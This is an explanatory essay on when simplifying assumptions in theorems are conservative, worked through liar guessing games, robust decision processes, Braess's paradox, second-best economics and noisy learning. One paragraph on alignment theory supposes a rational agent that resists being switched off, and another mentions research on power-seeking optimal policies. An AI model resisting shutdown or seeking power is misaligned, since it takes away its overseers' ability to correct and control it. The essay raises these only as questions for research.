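# When simplifying assumptions are conservative and when they hide difficulty

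## What it means for a simplifying assumption to be conservative

A simplifying assumption is a claim that a theorist adopts to make a problem tractable, usually knowing it to be false. For example, economists assume that traders never miscalculate, and control engineers assume that machines obey known equations exactly. Many such assumptions idealize an agent or an environment by giving it a property that no real one has exactly, such as unlimited computation, perfect rationality or noise-free observations.

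Theorists prove two main kinds of result about these idealized cases. A guarantee is a theorem that some method achieves a stated performance under stated conditions. An impossibility result is a theorem that no method of a stated kind can achieve a stated performance. Strictly, either theorem covers only the idealized case, but people want to apply it to real ones. Sometimes the result carries over, and sometimes it doesn't because the idealization assumed away the hard part of the problem.

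Idealization can still be reasonable. Ladyman, in *Idealization*, calls it ubiquitous in science and gives the example of Newton's first law, which describes a body under no external forces, although there are probably no such bodies. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin argued in 1985 that scientists may idealize to make a model easier to compute with, as long as later science can, at least in principle, replace the idealization with something truer. Knuuttila and Morgan, in *Deidealization*, study the difficulties modellers face when they try to do this, and note that philosophers have paid the process little direct attention.

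Safety engineers call an assumption conservative if it errs in the harmless direction. The British nuclear industry's guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), explains the term as "being on the safe side". Suppose the best estimate of a worker's radiation dose in some accident is 15 millisieverts, but the analyst assumes 60. If the plant meets its dose limit at 60, it also meets it at 15.

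In a theorem, a simplifying assumption is conservative if, whenever the conclusion holds under it, the conclusion also holds in the realistic case. An assumption hides difficulty if a method solves the problem under it but fails or becomes far less efficient without it. Other assumptions fall in between, because they are not conservative but dropping them weakens the result only slightly. Adding realism can therefore weaken the original result (slightly or fatally), strengthen it, or leave it unchanged.

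### The Rényi–Ulam game

A guessing game illustrates all three outcomes. One player thinks of a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000, and the other has to find it by asking yes/no questions. If the answers are always truthful, 20 questions are enough, because each question can halve the remaining candidates and 2^20 = 1,048,576. Nineteen questions are too few, because the guesser needs a different pattern of answers for each number and 19 answers have only 2^19 = 524,288 possible patterns. The game therefore has a guarantee that 20 questions suffice and an impossibility result that no strategy with fewer questions can find every number.

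The simplifying assumption here is that the answerer always tells the truth. Alfréd Rényi in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam independently in 1976, asked what happens if the answerer may lie. With at most one lie, the guesser needs 25 questions. Andrzej Pelc proved this in 1987, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

Twenty-four questions fail because they allow too few patterns of answers. With q questions, each number can now produce q + 1 patterns, one fully truthful and one for each place where the lie might fall. The guesser can't tell two numbers apart if they share a pattern, so 24 questions would require 25 million different patterns, but only 2^24, about 16.8 million, exist. With 25 questions, the guesser needs 26 million and has about 33.6 million.

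Counting alone doesn't prove that a 25-question strategy exists, but Osthus and Watkinson describe one. The guesser writes the candidates in binary and uses 20 questions to ask for each digit. That leaves 21 candidates: one that fits every answer, and 20 that each fit all answers but one. If the secret number is among those 20, the answerer has used the lie and must now be truthful. The guesser next asks whether the number belongs to a group containing the perfectly fitting candidate and 11 of the others. A "no" leaves ten candidates: the nine outside the group, plus the perfectly fitting one in case this "no" was the lie. No lies remain, so the guesser can find the number with four ordinary halvings. After a "yes", the guesser uses the same method with smaller groups, and four more questions are again enough.

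If the answerer may lie, 20 questions no longer suffice, but it is still true that fewer than 20 cannot suffice. This impossibility result still holds because an answerer who may lie may also choose not to, so any strategy that works against a possible liar also works against an honest player. How far this reasoning extends beyond guessing games depends on further logical conditions. The assumption of truthful answers is therefore conservative for the impossibility result but not for the guarantee that 20 questions suffice, and it makes no sense to ask whether the assumption is conservative without specifying a conclusion.

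In reactor safety analysis, the IAEA, which publishes international nuclear safety standards, warns that one set of pessimistic input values may not give a pessimistic result for every safety criterion, and recommends choosing the values separately for each. The Safety Directors Forum gives the example of an analyst who exaggerates the consequences of an accident. The analyst may therefore require more inspections, and the maintenance workers who carry them out receive real radiation doses. The exaggeration is conservative for the claim that the accident dose stays under its limit, but not for the claim that the overall risk is as low as it reasonably could be.

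Assuming truthful answers hides little difficulty if only one lie is allowed. The best strategy then needs 25 questions instead of the original 20, while the obvious remedy of asking every question three times and going with the majority takes 60. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) cites the known result that k lies bring the total to roughly log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n questions for n numbers. For a million numbers, each further lie adds a little over four questions.

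### Random errors

Now suppose that nobody is lying, but the line is bad, and each answer has a fixed chance p of arriving wrong, independently of the rest. The guesser can no longer be certain of finding the number, because however many questions they ask, the errors could happen to point to a wrong one. At best, a strategy can find the number with a probability as close to 1 as the guesser likes.

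What such an answer is worth comes from information theory. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, considers a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. A natural guess is that 990 bits of information get through. The right figure is about 919, because the receiver does not know which digits are the wrong ones, and that ignorance has a price too. In general each digit, or each yes/no answer, carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

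H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the entropy of the error, a measure of how uncertain the receiver is about whether it happened.

Singling out one number in a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. At an error rate of 10%, H(p) is about 0.469, so each answer carries about 0.531 bits, and dividing gives 37.5, or about 38 questions. Rényi showed that this ratio is the right count to leading order for a constant chance of success. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, showed that the number of extra questions needed for greater confidence grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the chance of a wrong final answer that the guesser will tolerate. For a million numbers, their formula without its lower-order terms gives an average of about 42 questions to be right 99% of the time, and about 53 to be wrong only once in a million games.

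The number of questions needed rises quickly with the error rate. The same division gives almost 700 questions at a 40% error rate and about 69,000 at 49%. At 50%, each answer carries zero bits, and Shannon observes that the receiver could just as well discard the channel and flip a coin. In that case the assumption of truthful answers hides the entire difficulty, because no number of questions is enough.

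Past 50%, the trend reverses. An answerer who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is wrong 10% of the time, provided the guesser knows the error rate and reverses each answer. The common habit of picking a more extreme value "to be safe" can therefore make the results worse. A guesser who prepared for a 90% error rate but faced a 10% one would turn mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones.

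The error rate alone doesn't fully describe the realistic case, because it also matters whether the errors are random or placed by an adversary. Dagan and colleagues report that if an adversary may falsify up to a fixed fraction of all the answers, the guesser can win only when that fraction is below one third. If the errors are random, the guesser can still win at a rate of one third, but needs around 244 questions.

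### Where realism helps or changes nothing

People pick some numbers, such as birthdays and round figures, more often than others, and a guesser who knows how likely each number is can exploit this. The lowest average number of truthful answers such a guesser needs is between H and H + 1, where H is now the entropy of the choice of number. This entropy is the sum, over all the numbers, of each one's probability times log₂ of 1 over that probability. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) starts from this classical result.

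Suppose the answerer picks 7 half the time and otherwise picks evenly from the rest. Then H is about 10.97. The guesser can first ask "Is it 7?" and ask 20 more questions only if the answer is no, for an average of 11 questions. If all numbers are equally likely, the best average is about 19.95.

In this case, the more realistic assumption made the guesser's task easier and overturned an impossibility result. "No strategy averages fewer than 19 questions" is true when all numbers are equally likely but false when the player is fond of 7. "20 questions suffice on average" is true in both cases. The assumption of equal likelihood is therefore conservative for the guarantee but not for the impossibility result, the reverse of what happened with truthful answers. The uneven habits make no difference if the guesser cares about the worst case, the least favourable number the answerer might pick.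 Every number is still possible, so the guesser still needs 20 questions. The strategy that opens with 7 is slightly worse by that standard, since it can take 21.

Other changes leave a result untouched for less obvious reasons. The 25-question strategy above lets the guesser hear each answer before choosing the next question, but 25 questions are still enough if the guesser must write them all down beforehand. Krieger (2012), in *Ulam's Game and Error Correcting Codes*, sets out a solution to this version by Ivan Niven. Twenty of the questions ask for the binary digits of the secret number. The other five are checks that ask whether the count of ones in a certain group of digits is odd or even. Niven numbers the 25 answers and arranges the groups so that the labels of the failed checks add up to the position of the lie. If the 13th answer is false, the checks labelled 1, 4 and 8 fail, and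 1 + 4 + 8 = 13.

With a million numbers and one lie, the freedom to react to answers saves no questions, though for some other ranges it saves one. It matters more when the adversary may falsify a fraction of the answers. A guesser who must fix the questions beforehand can then win only if that fraction is at most one quarter, while one who can react can win whenever it is below one third. At 30%, the idealization that was harmless in the first case determines whether the guesser can win. A claim that an assumption is conservative must therefore specify both the conclusion and the realistic case.

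### Several idealizations at once

Real situations usually depart from the ideal in more than one way. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) combines random errors with unequal likelihoods. The leading term is H/(1 − H(p)), as one would hope, and there are further terms, including one for the confidence required. For the player who likes 7, on a line with 10% errors, the leading term is about 21, close to the 20 of the original game. Allowing errors nearly doubles the count and allowing unequal likelihoods nearly halves it, so a theorist who dropped both idealizations together could easily conclude that neither had mattered.

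Pessimistic values in different parts of a calculation can cancel each other out or mask an important physical effect, which the IAEA gives as one reason why analysts rarely use fully conservative reactor calculations any more. Pessimistic values can also compound. The Safety Directors Forum imagines an analyst who sets three quantities in a dose estimate at ten times their best estimates. If the dose is their product, it comes out a thousand times too high, possibly without the analyst noticing. Testing assumptions one at a time, as in the game above, is a good way to learn what each contributes, but it doesn't show their combined effect.

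### Why alignment theory depends on the question

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and much of its theory is about systems more capable than any that researchers can test. This makes it unusually important to know whether an idealization is conservative. Anyone who doubts the figure of 25 can check it by questioning a liar and counting the questions. But a theorist who proves that a perfectly rational agent would resist being switched off has no such agent to test, and the future system in question will not be perfectly rational either. Whether the theorem applies to that system has to be settled largely by arguing about whether the assumption of rationality was conservative for that conclusion. Alignment researchers defend their idealizations in several ways, and experiments on existing systems can support some of those defences.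 But treating an existing system as a stand-in for a more capable one is another simplifying assumption, which may or may not be conservative.

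## Which results carry over by logic alone

In the guessing game, nearly every change of assumption required a new calculation. For worst-case results, a short argument shows in advance which changes are safe.

It needs some notation. A policy π is a complete rule for acting, which fixes what the agent does after anything it might observe. An environment u is one way the rest of the world might be, including the behaviour of any opponents. J(π, u) is the score that the policy earns in that environment, and higher is better. If the agent may choose any policy in a set Π, and the environment may be any member of a set U, the best score the agent can be sure of is the minimax value

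V(Π, U) = max over π in Π of min over u in U of J(π, u).

The formula finds each policy's score in the environment where it does worst, then picks the policy whose worst score is highest. In the guessing game, a policy is a questioning strategy, an environment is a secret number together with a plan for lying, and J is minus the number of questions. V is −20 if the answerer is honest and −25 if the answerer can lie once.

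### Enlarging the two sets

Suppose U′ contains every environment in U. Each policy's worst score over U′ is then no higher than its worst score over U, because the environment that produced its worst score in U is also in U′. Since no policy's worst score rises, the highest of these scores can't rise either, so V(Π, U′) ≤ V(Π, U).

Now suppose U stays fixed and Π grows to Π′. Each old policy keeps its worst score. The agent can still choose the best of the old policies, and a new policy may be better. Therefore V(Π′, U) ≥ V(Π, U).

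*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example that shows both effects. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. Rewards can arrive at every second step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ < 1. An agent that knows which action leads to the reward gets a total discounted reward of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74 if γ is 0.9.

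Now suppose there are two possible environments, one that rewards the first action and one that rewards the second. Without memory, the agent's best worst-case strategy is to toss a coin every time, which earns half as much, about 2.37. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, then stick with that action if it was rewarded and switch permanently if it wasn't. It loses only half of the first reward on average and earns about 4.29. Enlarging U lowered the value, and enlarging Π recovered most of the loss.

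### The two safe directions

A guarantee of this kind means that some policy in Π scores at least c in every environment in U. If the real environments are a subset of U, the same policy still scores at least c in all of them, so the guarantee still holds. An impossibility result means that every policy in Π scores below c somewhere in U. A weaker agent has only some of the policies in Π, and each of them still scores below c somewhere in U, so the impossibility result holds for that agent too.

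| What realism does | "Some policy always scores at least c" | "No policy always scores at least c" |
|---|---|---|
| Adds environments | may fail | still holds |
| Removes environments | still holds | may fail |
| Adds policies | still holds | may fail |
| Removes policies | may fail | still holds |

"May fail" means only that the argument doesn't show whether the result carries over. For example, making the guesser write down all the questions beforehand removes policies, but 25 questions were still enough to find one number among a million when one answer could be a lie.

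The argument also requires one set to contain the other, so it does not extend a guarantee for a thousand environments to the real one unless the real one is among them. An analyst who builds U from data may not be sure that it contains the true environment. The policy then achieves its guaranteed score with at least the probability that U contains the true environment; Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise. If that probability is 95%, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability.

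The score J also has to stay the same. If J deducts computing time for the real agent but not for the ideal one, the table doesn't apply. The table also covers only whether a good policy exists, not whether anyone can find one. Grand-Clément proves that even computing the worst score of one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time for all large problems.

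I think a more common obstacle for bounded agents in general is that replacing unlimited players with realistic ones shrinks both sets at once. The agent loses policies, which can only lower V, and its opponents lose attacks, which can only raise it. The argument gives the sign of each change but not of their sum.

### Optimal policies and averages

Many theorems describe the form of the best policy instead of its score, and these may fail to carry over whether U grows or shrinks. In the two-action example, an agent that knows which action pays can repeat it without memory or coin tosses, but with two possible environments the best policy needs both. If we add two more environments, one where both actions pay and one where neither does, every policy scores zero in the environment where neither pays. All policies then have the same worst score, so "always take the first action" is optimal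 again. The value fell each time U grew, from 4.74 with one environment to 4.29 with two and 0 with four, but the simplest optimal policy became more complicated and then simple again.

This is an extreme case of a general result. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), if the response to each action in each state can vary independently of all the others, some optimal policy uses neither memory nor randomness. But randomizing can improve the worst case if the responses to different actions in the same state are linked, as they are when exactly one of two actions gives a reward. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) credits this finding to Wiesemann and colleagues.

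An agent can score almost as well as the best policy without behaving like it. With γ at 0.9, an agent could follow the best policy for its first 50 choices and then take the losing action for ever. It would give up only about 0.0001 of its 4.29, because rewards that late are worth almost nothing. The table therefore does not cover theorems about whether optimal policies seek power, which alignment researchers have studied closely.

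Adding an environment can also raise or lower the best average score, where the average weights each environment by an assigned probability, called a prior. With the two original environments equally likely, the best average is 4.29. Adding an equally likely third environment raises it to about 4.44 if both actions yield a reward there, and lowers it to about 2.86 if neither does. Adding an environment can never raise the worst-case value, which stays at 4.29 in the first case and drops to zero in the second.

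The theorist can restore the safe direction by choosing the policy with the best worst-case average over a set of priors. This set takes the place of U, so enlarging it cannot raise the value. However, a large set may include priors that nobody finds plausible. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys this approach and traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order.

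### Braess's paradox

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that giving every player an extra option can make the equilibrium outcome worse, even though Π grows.

Suppose 4,000 drivers want to get from Start to End through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes if T drivers use it, and the road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, so Start to B takes 45 minutes and B to End takes T/100 minutes. In equilibrium the drivers split evenly, and each one takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

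Now somebody builds a road from A to B with a travel time of effectively zero. The narrow road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even if everyone uses it, so it is faster than the 45-minute road from Start to B. From A, a driver can cross to B in almost no time and take the other narrow road to End, which also takes at most 40 minutes and is faster than the 45-minute road from A. Every driver therefore goes Start–A–B–End, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back, because either of the old routes would now take 85 minutes.

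The monotonicity argument holds for a single decision-maker in a fixed environment. If all the other drivers kept to their routes, an extra road could not hurt the remaining one. But the others also respond to the new road, which changes each driver's environment. A planner who assigned all the routes would face a single maximization over a larger set, so the new road could not do harm. By sending 500 drivers across it and splitting the rest evenly, the planner could cut the average slightly, from 65 minutes to about 64.7. Braess's web page, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, makes the same point, that there is no real paradox once one distinguishes an equilibrium from an optimum.

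The direction of the effect can also vary with the amount of traffic. The network in Braess's original paper, which Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, translated into English, has the same shape but different travel times. Working through its formulas gives these equilibrium times:

| Traffic | Without the extra road | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 52 |
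| 6 | 83 | 92 |
| 20 | 160 | 160 |

The extra road helps everyone in light traffic, when all drivers use it, does harm in intermediate traffic, and has no effect in heavy traffic, when nobody uses it. Leaving a minor road out of a model for simplicity can therefore make travel times look better, worse or the same, and a theorist can't tell which without solving for the equilibrium with and without the road.

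### The theory of the second best

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Welfare economists had listed the conditions for an ideal economy, in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. One condition is that each good's price equals its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. No real economy meets all of these conditions, but meeting as many as possible seemed sensible.

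Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that this doesn't follow. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) quotes their theorem: if a constraint rules out one of the conditions, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) reproduces Lancaster's account of his example, an economy with a competitive sector, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly that the government regulates. The government should generally set the regulated price above marginal cost, although in an ideal economy it would set the price equal to marginal cost.

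Suppose the monopoly that can't be changed runs the trains and charges too much, and the government sets bus fares. If bus fares equaled cost, too many people would take buses instead of trains. Higher bus fares correct this, but they also lead some people to give up both and buy something else, so the best fare balances these two effects.

A small formula shows the mechanism. Let x and y be the markups on trains and buses, and suppose the harm to the economy is

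x² + y² − 2axy,

where a, between −1 and 1, measures how the two markets interact. If the government controls both markups, the best choice is x = y = 0. If x is stuck at 1, the harm becomes (y − a)² + 1 − a², and the best choice is y = a. With a = 0.8, meeting the ideal condition y = 0 gives a harm of 1, while breaking it with y = 0.8 gives only 0.36.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that a government that doesn't know a should stick to the ideal rule. His conclusion follows from the formula under his assumptions. If a is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the expected harm is 1 + y², which is lowest at y = 0. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, replies that real governments start from an economy already full of distortions, and may not know which direction of change from the current setting would be an improvement. Ng's reasoning would then favour leaving every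 policy as it is. Lipsey also disputes the assumption that each further step away from the ideal does more harm than the last. Once a tax on peanuts is high enough to stop people buying them, raising it further has no effect. The first disagreement is about whether the uncertainty is centred on the ideal value or the present one, which depends on what the government knows about the market.

The theorem also applies outside economics. Lipsey notes that it covers the maximization of any objective, and Wiens (2020), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation to apply it elsewhere. The theorem is relevant to modelling because a modeller can try to maximize accuracy. In the guessing game with both random errors and a favourite number, the two departures from the ideal nearly cancelled, so correcting only for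 the errors would have made the prediction much worse.

The theorem applies only when the quantities trade off against each other and their contributions to the total are not separable, as Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. In the formula above, setting a to zero makes the two markups separable, so y = 0 is best whatever the value of x. Schwarz thinks that if several basic goods contribute separately to the total, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state may well be the one closest to the ideal.

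### Small errors and how they grow

Many idealizations are nearly true, and for these the size of the change in a result matters more than its direction. A result is continuous in an assumption if we can keep the change in its conclusion as small as we like by keeping the departure from the assumption small enough.

Some results hold when the error is exactly zero but fail when there is any error at all. For example, suppose a quantity doubles every second. If it starts at exactly zero, it stays there for ever, but if it starts at one billionth, it passes 1 after 30 seconds and keeps growing. The claim that it stays below 1 for ever therefore fails for every positive starting value, however small. The claim that it stays below 1 for ten seconds tolerates small errors, because ten doublings multiply the starting value by only 1,024. It holds for any starting value below about a thousandth.

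That multiplier is an amplification factor, a number K such that an error of size ε in the assumption changes the result by at most Kε. For the doubling quantity, K is 2^T after T seconds.

The guessing game contains both kinds of result. At any positive rate of random error, the player can no longer be certain of finding the number. The leading term for the number of questions, log₂ n/(1 − H(p)), approaches its error-free value continuously as the error rate p shrinks, but it has no finite amplification factor at zero. An error rate of one in a thousand adds about 0.23 questions, or 230 times the error rate, and a rate of one in a million adds about 430 times the error rate. This ratio keeps growing as p falls, though too slowly to matter in practice.

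Where a factor exists, it also limits the damage from optimizing against a wrong model. Let û be the model and u the truth, and suppose the error between them changes any policy's score by at most Kε. Let π̂ be the best policy according to the model and π\* the truly best one. Then

J(π̂, u) ≥ J(π̂, û) − Kε ≥ J(π\*, û) − Kε ≥ J(π\*, u) − 2Kε.

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The agent therefore loses at most 2Kε by trusting the model. The factor of 2 is needed because the model may overvalue the policy the agent chose and also undervalue the one it should have chosen. Kuhn and colleagues note that several fields have their own name for this tendency of optimization to exploit model errors, such as "the optimizer's curse". The bound holds only if K covers every policy the agent might choose, including odd ones nobody would have thought to test.

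Kuhn and colleagues also give a formula for K that applies to a wide range of decisions under uncertainty. They measure the error in a probability distribution by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the true distribution is within r of the estimate, the risk exceeds its estimated value by at most r times the product of two constants. One is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the uncertain quantity, and the other depends on how the decision-maker measures risk.

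For example, suppose a shop loses $3 for every unit by which demand differs from its order, and its forecast distribution is off by a distance of 2 units. The amplification factor for its average loss is 3, so that loss can be at most $6 higher than the shop expects. If the shop instead cares about its average loss on the worst 5% of days, the second constant is 1/0.05 = 20. The amplification factor is then 3 × 20 = 60, and the same forecast error can make that loss up to $120 higher than expected.

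It also matters whether the same factor K works for every system. A uniform bound has a single K for all systems of a given kind, while a system-dependent bound allows each system its own K, which could be enormous. The doubling quantity has a factor for each time span T, but no single factor works for every T.

Traffic shows the same difference. The idealization is that drivers follow a planner's routes, and the ratio of selfish to planned travel time measures how much worse traffic gets without it. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if travel times rise linearly with traffic, this ratio is never more than 4/3 on any network, so someone can rely on that bound without knowing the road layout. In the example with 4,000 drivers, the ratio is about 1.24.

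With steeper congestion, no such number exists. Sadler's lecture slides, *Environmental Networks*, use two parallel roads, one of which always takes 1 hour while the other takes x^k hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower than the first, and they all spend an hour. A planner would move some of them to the first road to reduce the average travel time. The ratio of the selfish average to the planner's is 4/3 for k = 1, about 3.5 for k = 10 and about 18 for k = 100, and it grows without limit. The ratio is finite for each k, but someone who doesn't know k can't bound it. Similarly, in a well-known case from feedback control, every system in a family tolerates some error in its model, but no fixed amount of error is safe for all of them.

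## Noise and wrong models in learning

Learning theory studies how many examples and how much computing time a program needs to find a good general rule. Suppose the examples are patients' temperatures, each labelled "ill" or "well", and the program considers only rules of the form "ill if the temperature is at least t". It has to choose a t that lets it label future patients from the same population accurately enough.

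In 1984 Leslie Valiant gave the standard definition of successful learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The examples come independently from an unknown distribution, and a rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example. For every distribution, the learner must have probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule with error at most ε.

The usual idealization is that the problem is realizable, meaning that one of the rules the learner considers labels every example correctly. Here, some temperature perfectly separates the ill from the well. The learner can then set t to the lowest temperature among the ill patients it has seen. The error exceeds 1% only if the sample includes none of the 1% of patients just above the true threshold. The probability of this is 0.99^n for n patients, which is below 5% when n is 299.

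Real patients can be ill without a fever, so no temperature threshold classifies every patient correctly. The learner can then aim only for an error of at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the error of the best rule it considers. Theorists call this agnostic learning. Realizable learning is the special case where OPT is zero, so any impossibility result for it also holds for agnostic learning.

### What imperfect rules cost in data

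In the realizable case, a single mistake rules out a threshold. In the agnostic case every threshold makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates, which takes more data. Telling a 50% error rate from a 51% one with 95% confidence takes about 27,000 examples. If the rates are 1% and 2%, about 1,600 are enough, so the extra data needed without realizability grows gradually with the noise.

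For richer sets of rules, the amount of data needed also depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1, because they can label one temperature either way but can't call the lower of two temperatures "ill" and the higher one "well". Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner needs about d/ε examples in the realizable case and d/ε² in the agnostic case. With d = 10 and ε = 1%, that is about 1,000 examples versus 100,000.

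The older proofs that agnostic learning is possible whenever realizable learning is went through a property called uniform convergence, which means that a large enough sample estimates the error of every rule at once. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, found a more direct argument that also works where this property fails. They turn any realizable learner into an agnostic one in three steps:

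1. Collect some examples without labels. With 1,000 different temperatures, thresholds can label them in only 1,001 ways.
2. For each of these labellings, pretend that it is correct and run the realizable learner on it. This produces 1,001 candidate rules.
3. Collect fresh examples with their real labels, and keep the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes.

One of the labellings in the second step is what the best rule would produce. For that labelling the problem is realizable, so the learner's output disagrees with the best rule on at most ε/2 of patients, and its error is at most OPT + ε/2. The fresh examples are then needed only to pick a candidate whose error is within ε/2 of the best candidate's.

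The argument settles how much data the learner needs, but the computation can take impractically long. Suppose the rules are halfspaces, which give each of several measurements a weight and answer "ill" if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. With 20 measurements, halfspaces can label 1,000 patients in about 7 × 10^41 ways, and the second step would run the learner on each labeling. Hopkins and colleagues point out that no efficient reduction can exist unless P = NP, because learning halfspaces is easy in the realizable case but NP-hard in the agnostic one, at least if the learner must output a halfspace.

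The same thing happens in online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) describes a standard way to turn a realizable learner that makes at most M mistakes into an agnostic one. Over T rounds, the agnostic learner makes about √(MT log T) more mistakes than the best rule. For M = 10 and T = 10,000, that is roughly 960 extra mistakes, which is tolerable. But when the realizable learner is the best possible one, the method keeps about T^M simulated experts, or about 10^40 in this example.

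### Learning a parity function

A parity function has a secret set of bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of those bits are ones. Suppose an input has three bits and the secret set is the first and third. The learner sees three examples: 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1, and 111 has label 0. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be 1 for the bits in the secret set and 0 for the others. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the examples give

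c₁ + c₂ = 1

c₂ + c₃ = 1

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third gives c₃ = 1. The second then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, solves the noise-free problem quickly even for thousands of bits.

If noise flips the first label to 0, the same steps give c₃ = 0, c₂ = 1 and c₁ = 1, so the learner concludes that the secret set is the first and second bits. That rule mislabels four of the eight possible inputs, so one wrong label has made the learner no more accurate than random guessing. A fourth example might reveal a contradiction, but it wouldn't show which label was wrong.

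Noise at an error rate of 10% less than doubles the amount of data needed. Each label still carries about 0.531 bits of information, as each answer did in the guessing game, so about 1,900 examples are enough to identify a parity function on 1,000 bits, compared with about 1,000 without noise. The difficulty is finding the function that fits best among 2^1000 candidates.

A cleverer method is to pick 1,000 independent examples, assume that all their labels are right, solve the equations, and check the answer against other examples. At a 10% error rate, the labels are all right about once in 6 × 10^45 tries. For a 100-bit function at the same error rate, they are all right about once in 38,000 tries, which is easy for a computer. If the error rate is only 0.1%, they are all right more than a third of the time even for a 1,000-bit function. The noise-free result therefore holds for any given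 size if the error rate is low enough, but no positive rate is low enough for every size.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a faster method for large problems with a constant error rate. It starts from the observation that Gaussian elimination adds examples together, and that this amplifies noise. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

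1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2.

For a 100-bit function, Gaussian elimination typically adds together about 50 examples to isolate one bit of the secret. At a noise rate of η = 10%, the sum is right only about seven more times per million than a coin toss.

Blum and colleagues reduce the number of additions by using far more examples. For 100 bits, they might split each input into five blocks of 20 bits and collect about 5 million examples. They group the examples that agree on the last block and add one member of each group to the rest of that group, which turns the last block into zeros. After three more rounds, only the first block can contain ones, and each remaining example is the sum of just 16 originals. A sum of 16 labels is right 51.4% of the time, so a majority vote over a few thousand repetitions can recover a bit of the secret.

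With the best block sizes, the method takes 2^O(n/log n) steps for n bits, and as many examples. This is better than 2^n but still far from polynomial. Knowing that the secret set is small helps, since there are only about 166 million possible three-bit sets among 1,000 bits. However, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* (2025) notes that for secret sets of k bits, no known algorithm avoids an exponent proportional to k.

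### Whether noisy parity is still hard

Cryptographers build encryption schemes on the assumption that noisy parity is hard, but nobody has proved it. In 2026, AI systems overturned several long-standing beliefs about hard problems. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI proved in October that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Many other hardness results had assumed this hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes much longer than polynomial time.

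The bound from Blum and colleagues had not been improved by June 2026, when *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) listed the best known algorithms for noisy parity. The paper also lists an algorithm that needs only n^(1+ε) examples, for small ε, but takes 2^O(n/log log n) steps. The AI-found attacks that Anthropic has published are on other problems. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on weakened versions of standard ciphers. In November, the company published a quantum attack on lattice cryptography, a related field. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers estimated this attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations and found no new attack for conventional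 computers.

One AI result points towards hardness. In August OpenAI proved that a lattice problem is NP-hard to solve even approximately. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), Peikert explains that the new step in the proof concerns the nearest codeword problem, the version of noisy parity with worst-case inputs and errors. The proof doesn't settle the case of random errors. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also found cryptographic weaknesses separate from the published papers, so the public record may be incomplete.

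### Methods that use only averages

Random noise harms most learning problems much less than it harms parity. Michael Kearns explained why in 1993 with the statistical query model. In this model, the learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for the probability that a random example has some property, such as "the first test is positive and the patient is ill", and the answer is accurate to within a tolerance τ.

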